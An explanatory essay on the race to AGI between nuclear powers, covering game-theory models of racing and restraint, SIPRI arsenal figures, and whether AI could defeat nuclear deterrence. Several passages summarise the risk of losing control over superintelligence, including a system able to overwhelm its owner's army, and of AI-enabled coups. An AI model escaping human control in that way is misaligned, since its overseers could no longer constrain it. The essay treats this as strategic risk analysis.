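# The Military Race to AGI and the Case for a First Mover Without Military Access

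## What is an AGI arms race, and what does "military access" mean?

An AGI arms race is a contest in which states try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before their rivals, because each fears what a rival could do if it had AGI first. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The two countries that lead AI development, the United States and China, both own nuclear weapons. In a race, these two states, which already deter each other, would be pursuing a technology that some analysts fear could undo that deterrence. One proposed solution is for the first very powerful system to belong to an actor without a strategic arsenal, meaning nuclear weapons or other weapons able to cripple a whole state. The candidates are a company, a state with no nuclear weapons of its own, and an international project.

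### From AGI to a decisive lead

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as a system that does most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) require at least human-level performance in every cognitive domain. Covering most tasks is much easier than covering every domain, so forecasters who give different years for AGI may have different systems in mind.

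Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might follow closely on AGI, partly because a machine that only matched people at reasoning would still have a computer's speed and memory. As Levin and Maas point out, an AI that read no better than a high-school student could still memorise everything on Wikipedia. The larger reason is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Rendall and colleagues describe several loops that could reinforce one another. Better AI finds better algorithms, helps design better chips and helps factories mass-produce them, and each of these gains makes AI better at the same tasks. Progress also attracts investment, which buys more hardware. Rendall and colleagues think AI engineers' heavy use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of this process.

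William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are guesses about something nobody has observed. Rendall and colleagues also point readers to critics of the idea that progress could accelerate this sharply, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who published *Against the singularity hypothesis* in 2025.

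The first mover is the company, state or coalition that first controls a system powerful enough to shift the balance of power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Moving first does not guarantee such a lead, but faster progress makes a lead of any given length more significant. If a century of progress fits into a decade, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. However, some analysts maintain that espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and even a brilliant weapon design still has to be manufactured.

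*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that a lead in the race could give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival that keeps its deterrent can still refuse the leader's demands.

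### How near AGI is

Forecasts have moved closer over the past few years. Levin and Maas reported in 2020 that a large proportion of AI researchers expected AI to outperform humans at many or all tasks within four or five decades. The 2023 survey put the even-odds date for nearly all tasks at 2047. By 2026, Rendall and colleagues write, many people expected AGI within a decade and a few held that it had already arrived. (Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors made a case of that kind in *Nature* the same year.)

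In 2026, the fast camp's forecasts for AGI range from "now" to the mid-2030s. The slow camp expects it to take a few decades. The survey's date of 2047 fairly represents that view, though the experts answered three years ago and estimates have since fallen swiftly. An even chance by 2047 also means an even chance that AGI comes later or never. Some of the slow camp's case concerns what happens after AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argue that new ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. This would spread out the consequences even if AGI came early.

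Leaders only need to believe one of the nearer dates for a race to start. Rendall and colleagues suspect that most policymakers do not yet believe any of them and are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

### Commercial races and arms races

In a commercial technology race, companies compete for customers, staff and investment. Losing market share can ruin a company, but its country can usually still buy the winner's product. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because it fears the other side's. The loser expects to be coerced or conquered, and buying the winner's product would not prevent that.

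The two are hard to tell apart in AI because the same data centre can train a customer-service assistant and a tool for breaking into a power grid. The source of the money doesn't reliably distinguish them either. In 2020 Levin and Maas estimated that an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, would cost around $80 billion a year, which they thought the private sector could not afford. Five years later Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. Private firms had taken up work that Levin and Maas expected only a few rich states to attempt, and the firms had commercial reasons to do it.

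A better test is how governments behave. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already in an AGI race, partly because they do not yet see secrecy and technology controls at the level that marked the nuclear arms race. Hendrycks and colleagues are much surer that a race is under way. They reason that states have no higher authority to call on for help, so they guard their relative power whether or not they want to dominate anyone. This explains why a race could start, but it is weaker evidence that one has started.

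Such races are driven by the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. The naval rivalry before the First World War is a standard example. Germany built a battle fleet, which its leaders justified as protection for German trade and colonies. Britain, which depended on imported food, saw the fleet as a threat to its survival and built more ships of its own. Germany then enlarged its programme. Each government could describe its own shipbuilding as defensive, but both ended up spending more and facing a more dangerous rival.

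A spy with a telescope could count battleships. AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, cannot easily be counted, and even its developers measure its abilities imprecisely. A government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is, or what the rival's systems are for, has reason to assume the worst.

### Nuclear deterrence and the states that rely on it

Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back from attacking if it expects unbearable damage in return. The threat of retaliation is credible only if the victim could still strike back after absorbing the first blow, an ability called second-strike capability. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving launchers around on land and burying missiles in hardened silos. Some also rely on satellites and radars that would let them fire before incoming warheads land. When two states both have a secure second-strike capability, neither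 can disarm the other by attacking first. Strategists call this stand-off mutual assured destruction.

Nine states own nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates their arsenals every year, and the figures below, for January 2026, come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles. "Deployed" warheads are the usable ones on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total includes usable warheads and retired ones awaiting dismantling.

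| State | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Total with retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none or very few | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | none or very few | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | none or very few | 60 |
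| World | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

All of these numbers are approximate. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea's figure is especially uncertain. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so outsiders now have less data for their estimates. Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads stand on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

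Nuclear deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, so the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how well it deters. Kristensen and Korda think that China normally keeps the vast majority of its 620 warheads in storage, away from their launchers, where a surprise attack might destroy them. China has been working to reduce this vulnerability. The US Department of Defense assesses that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, keeps missile submarines at sea almost continuously and has at least three early-warning satellites in orbit. Kristensen and Korda suggest that putting a few warheads on missiles, once early warning is in place, would strengthen China's ability to retaliate.

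According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), American advocates of nuclear weapons are pressing for more warheads on existing launchers in response to China's deployments. The two leading AI powers are thus already in a security dilemma, before anyone has built AGI.

### Three senses of military access

People who want an unarmed first mover need to define "unarmed". Military access can refer to any of three links between a first mover and armed force. The first mover may command a strategic arsenal, as the US government would if it built AGI in a state laboratory. Its host state may have an arsenal, whether or not the first mover approves. Finally, armed forces may have permission to use the first mover's systems.

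OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has no arsenal of its own, but it has the other two links to military power. It is based in the United States, which has 3,700 usable nuclear warheads, and it supplies the American armed forces. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for a secure platform that 3 million civilian and military staff use at the Pentagon, the US defence department (now also called the Department of War). After months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of tools for unclassified work at the end of August, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

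Either of those two links can exist without the other. A company could refuse to work with any military and still have its offices and data centres in a nuclear-armed state, whose government might one day demand access. A company in a country without nuclear weapons could sell to a foreign army.

Military use also varies in degree, from drafting a memo on an unclassified network to choosing a target. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI among eight companies whose systems the department will deploy on classified networks. Contract terms can limit military access without ending it, as in OpenAI's own classified deal. The deal permits all lawful uses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, but the models are to run only on cloud networks, which keeps them off devices in the field such as autonomous weapons. Outlook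 Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* describes three "red lines" in the deal, which cover surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The host-state link is also hard to define precisely. A non-nuclear state is one that has no nuclear weapons of its own, even if an ally's weapons protect it. Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Türkiye all fit that description, yet Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at bases in those countries and possibly in Britain. The bombs remain in American custody, but Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft have a role in delivering them. Saudi Arabia's connection to nuclear weapons is even less clear. After it signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available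 to the Saudis, but he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". A first mover in Amsterdam or Riyadh would therefore have a host state with no nuclear weapons of its own but some connection to an ally's.

Military use of AI can in principle extend to nuclear arsenals. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many of the systems states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. The usual assumption is that AI does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and monitoring forces, and has no role in decisions about targets and launches. Secrecy makes that assumption hard for outsiders to check.

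## Why would states race even if racing is dangerous?

A government may join a race to AGI even if it believes the race could end in catastrophe. Its decision depends mostly on what it expects its rival to do and how much it would gain by racing alone. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to work out how much each factor matters.

### Two states and two choices

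Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programme or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one state's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other state's payoffs mirror these. The payoffs are assumptions about how strongly a state might prefer one outcome to another, not measurements.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
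| State races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states here, with a payoff of 4. Restraining alone is the worst, with a payoff of 0, because the rival probably reaches AGI first. A state that races gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival also races. If the rival restrains with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from restraining and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3.

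A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to show restraint would expect a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it would race. If both governments think this way, each ends up with 2, even though both wanted mutual restraint, worth 4 to each, and thought the other would probably cooperate. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, because in either one a state would lose by changing course alone.

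If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than 4p for any probability p. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but trust cannot produce it. They would have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties for cheating. Much of the disagreement about racing is about whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint.

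### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still a serious contender. In the race to AGI, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake." If he is right, a democracy that holds back alone risks falling under the lasting control of an authoritarian state.

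Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the general case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while rivals do not gets a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is already racing or probably will. On these assumptions, they model the choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone.

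Advocates of racing can accept that AGI is dangerous. Many hope to manage the danger through alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers may need advanced systems to study, and such systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. Advocates also expect a lead to leave time for safety work. For example, a country two years ahead could spend one of those years on testing and still finish first.

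### Costs that the winner also bears

The most direct reply to this case, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), accepts its main premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. It concludes that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma anyway, because those premises also make racing far more dangerous for the state that races. Rivals might attack the project before it finished. If it finished, its owner might lose control of the system. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's institutions.

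Loss of control means people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does, even when it acts in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive military advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could overwhelm every army in the world could also overwhelm its owner's army. To give one state such a lead, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. A race would then tempt developers to move staff and computing power from control research to building the system.

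The domestic danger exists even if the AI works as intended. A company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment might control the only superintelligence in the country, which Katzke and Futerman think would make a successful coup far more likely. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in who held this power or what limits applied. This is a serious drawback of winning if the purpose of racing is to protect democracy.

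Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table lists the two players' payoffs in an unusual order, and this is the reading that fits their argument.) With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival also restrains itself is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if its inspectors sometimes missed violations. The threshold is low because they chose a high payoff for mutual restraint, so the example only illustrates their view.

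One of their own examples shows how a well-informed government might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the system, because building carries the lower risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

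This calculation treats domination by a rival as no better than human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton preferred even Nazi slavery to the risk of "drawing the final curtain on mankind" when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. A government that shared his view would accept a much higher chance of losing the race to avoid a small chance of extinction.

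### How much safety a racing team gives up

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how far competing teams would cut their precautions. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest team wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

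In the public-information case, every team knows every team's capability. Take a leader and one follower, and call the difference in their capabilities the lead. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − lead to overtake. Winning would then be worth about s − lead to the follower, since that is the probability that its AI would be safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

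s = lead/e.

If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

For bitter enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5 and reduces that chance to 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same leads allow safety levels of 0.4 and 1, so better relations can reduce the danger as effectively as a longer lead.

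This supports the safety-buffer argument as long as the lead stays the same when a state starts to race. But a rival that sees the race begin may invest more, which would shrink the lead. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival is least likely to attack the leading project if it thinks it can still win. It will think so only if the race is close, which leaves the leader almost no buffer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that a race becomes more dangerous the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two bitter enemies each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3. If neither team knows even its own capability, each does best with a safety level of 1/2, because at that level the benefit of a little more caution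 is cancelled out by the lower chance of winning. Full information thus raises the average risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the same example with five teams, uninformed teams choose a safety level of 1/5, since each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the teams are fully informed, the best team's average lead over the second falls to 1/6, and the risk rises to 83 per cent. This matters for any proposal to add a competitor to the race, even a peaceful one.

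### When a worse catastrophe deters a race

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the teams compete. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to compete in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research institute RAND.

In their model, each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. The countries choose simultaneously and agree about all these values.

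Suppose AGI is worth A to the country that builds it first and B to the country that comes second, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline raises its own chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears a shared loss, c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint can hold. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 per cent, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A shared loss of 1 then creates a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared loss of 3 creates a trust dilemma.

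If one country is already accelerating, however, both suffer the loss c whatever the other does. Accelerating still gains the other country 2 and adds no further loss, so it accelerates too. Taking both cases together, a country does better by restraining if the probability that its rival restrains is greater than 2/c, which is 2/3 when c is 3 and 1/10 when c is 20. Countries that fear a worse catastrophe need less trust in each other to restrain, but they always need some.

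In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and AI earns them ordinary returns in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if steady development earns good returns and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival cheats. This threat works only if cheating is detectable, and it weakens as AGI gets closer because fewer rounds remain to punish cheating. Short timelines therefore make restraint harder, except where fear of the catastrophe is already enough to deter each side.

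Abraham and colleagues do not estimate the value of winning or the harm from racing, so their model cannot show which game the United States and China are playing. They also acknowledge that governments may disagree about the risks. A government that considers loss of control far-fetched could race against one that is terrified of it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players near the end of a race using real options theory, which studies when to make an investment that cannot be undone. Greater risk normally makes waiting more attractive, but Tan argues that this does not hold when a disaster would hit both players no matter who caused it.

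Deploying AGI costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and is worth V, and in a winner-takes-all race the follower gets none of it. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The cost of disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I.

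Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. Leading has a higher expected payoff than following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player hurries to deploy a system that both would be better off without. A worse disaster enlarges this region and does not deter the race. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5.

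This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If both players could wait, neither would lose anything for the moment, which is better than losing 6. Tan explicitly treats the opponent's acceleration as the default once a race has begun. In RAND's terms, he sets the probability of restraint to zero, and at zero no catastrophe is large enough to deter anyone from racing. The two models agree on this, so the important question is whether the rival can still stop.

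Tan also leaves the value of waiting as a topic for future research. His model has a formula in which more research time makes AGI safer, but his thresholds only compare the payoffs at the moment of deployment. This is a large omission because extra time for safety research is one of the main benefits that advocates of restraint hope for.

Tan's treatment of rivals who distrust each other's competence holds up better. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. With D at 100, going first reduces the expected cost of disaster by 5, so the player will deploy once V exceeds 6.25 instead of 12.5. The more such a player fears a disaster, the more it wants to finish first, so both sides will hurry if each thinks it is the more careful one.

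For this reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race and thinks it might even accelerate the race. He expects such a warning to help only if it prompts regulators to change the payoffs. For example, they could make a developer post a large sum that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate.

Sharing the prize also changes the payoffs in Tan's model. If the follower were sure of 40 per cent of the value in the example above, neither player would deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. Monitoring has mixed effects. A leader can slow down if it sees that its rival is far behind, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. This fits the public-information case of *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams take more risk when they know the lead is small.

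Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the risk of catastrophe can deter a state from racing even when its rival is racing. In their model, a state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. They value a safe victory at 1 and let the harm from a catastrophe, C, be much larger. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable once C exceeds about 1.6, and that each state would pause whatever its rival did once C exceeded about 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, mutual restraint is stable once C exceeds about 0.8.

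Roussel and colleagues reach a different result from Tan because, in their model, caution by one state reduces the danger to both. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. In Tan's basic model, AGI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, and in RAND's, one reckless country is enough to cause the full harm. Roussel and colleagues' assumption is plausible for a leader that takes extra care and still finishes first, but much less plausible for a state that stops work altogether, because its rival would then build superintelligence.

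The model also shows why a leader and a laggard may disagree about a pause. Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2 and racing adds 0.15 to a state's speed. The leader would pause, even against a racing rival, once C exceeded about 1.4. The laggard would not join the pause until C exceeded about 3.6. Between those values, the leader would pause and the laggard would take advantage by racing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded from 2023 onwards. These facts show concern but provide little evidence of whether any government would give up a chance of victory, which is what C would have to measure.

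### How a state's choice affects its rival

So far, p has been a fixed estimate of what the rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply to advocates of racing is that a state can change p. A government that starts to race gives its rival a reason to do the same, and may convince the rival that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the major powers were in an AGI race in 2025, though what China is actually doing is a separate, empirical question. If no race has begun, governments that believe one is inevitable could start it.

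They also dispute the benefits of racing. A state might need to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and perhaps no single advance would be enough. If AI improved through thirty levels, for example, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could also stay close by stealing the trained model. They think AI companies probably won't be secure enough to rule out theft by a well-resourced state any time soon.

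Their reply to the alignment argument is that faster progress leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more dangerous one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value if the race keeps developers from stopping when a system fails one. And alignment would not prevent every catastrophe. A dictator could misuse a perfectly obedient AGI, and competition could lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines that follow instructions. Preventing such outcomes takes laws and negotiations, which AI cannot speed up nearly as much as it speeds up research.

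Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then change the payoffs to reflect these arguments. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it is more dangerous than advocates of racing think. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to mutual restraint. With these payoffs, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. A cautious government would therefore keep racing, even though they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

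The game becomes a trust dilemma only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, a change meant to reflect the benefits of cooperation and the dangers it avoids. If p is the probability that the other state will show restraint, restraint is then worth 5p and racing is worth 1 + 2p, so restraint is the better choice if p is above 1/3. The argument for a trust dilemma therefore has to show that races are dangerous and also that cooperation gives both states something they could not get alone, such as joint safety research or inspections that reassure each about the other.

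They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. But the case for racing does not require certainty. Even with their final payoffs, a government that thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 1.25 from holding back and 1.5 from racing.

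## Could AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Winning a race to AGI is worth much less if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. The military case for racing therefore depends on whether AGI could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say that most discussions of military AGI ignore this question, which they think matters more than who builds AGI first. They argue that if deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear powers will take dangerous steps to protect it, whoever is ahead.

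### Dominance below the nuclear level

Besides cyberweapons, Hendrycks and colleagues think that next-generation drones or new devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse might give a state "subnuclear dominance". A "strategic monopoly" would require something that exposes or blocks a rival's nuclear weapons, such as sensors that reveal every submarine or a shield that stops every missile. They also mention a "fog of war machine" that would confuse rivals with elaborate deceptions, and weapons that nobody has thought of yet. They present all of these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are.

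Military dominance below the nuclear level would still matter a great deal. A nuclear threat is credible only if the stakes are high enough, which is why America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win wars below that threshold more easily, and perhaps to start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

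In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues in detail that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, an intense conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

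Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, winning the race alone is worth less than advocates of racing assume. States without nuclear weapons would have more to fear. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks the first armies to use AGI well might also seize territory.

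### What a disarming attack would require

Aschenbrenner claims that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance, and thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. But the coalition could win without destroying every tank, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

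An attack on a nuclear power has to succeed almost completely. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 90 would survive. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons, block the order to fire them, or intercept whatever the victim launched.

It could also combine these methods. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. As Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, most of a country's weapons would then be in known places such as silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. The attacker would still have to find a handful of submarines at sea and intercept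 any missiles that survived.

### Finding submarines

An attacker would have to locate every missile submarine at sea and destroy them all at about the same time. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain why this is hard. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI could help an attacker by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and coordinating underwater drones.

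A high success rate against each submarine would not be enough, because a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine.

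Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding submarines. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in certain conditions, and satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Neither could follow a submarine all the time, so underwater drones would have to track it. By Pimpale's account, the United States could already track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

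The defender could jam the sensors, feed them false data or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that a country could keep missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them. The hardware for a worldwide search would also take years to build. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028 and would then need many more satellites and a large fleet of drones. A rival would see much of this work and have time to respond.

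### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or forests. AI could help an attacker more here than at sea. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Armies also parade their launchers in public, so an AI system could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available. It might then shrink the area an attacker had to search, or bomb, by orders of magnitude.

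This route could be quick, because much of it involves writing better software for data that a state already has. But the defender can also respond quickly by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and moving launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis, it could shoot down satellites. Pimpale accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, so his argument relies on catching launchers in their garrisons before the defender disperses them. A state that kept more launchers on the road would be harder to surprise, though patrols cost money and could alarm its rival.

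### Building a missile shield

A missile shield would have to stop nearly every warhead that survived the first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for this task, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead and the interceptors failed independently, each warhead would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the interceptors would run out after eleven warheads. There would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one of those eleven got through.

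Pimpale thinks AI could make a much larger shield affordable, with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can bankrupt the defender. But if AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the attacker has no comparable AI, the defender has the advantage.

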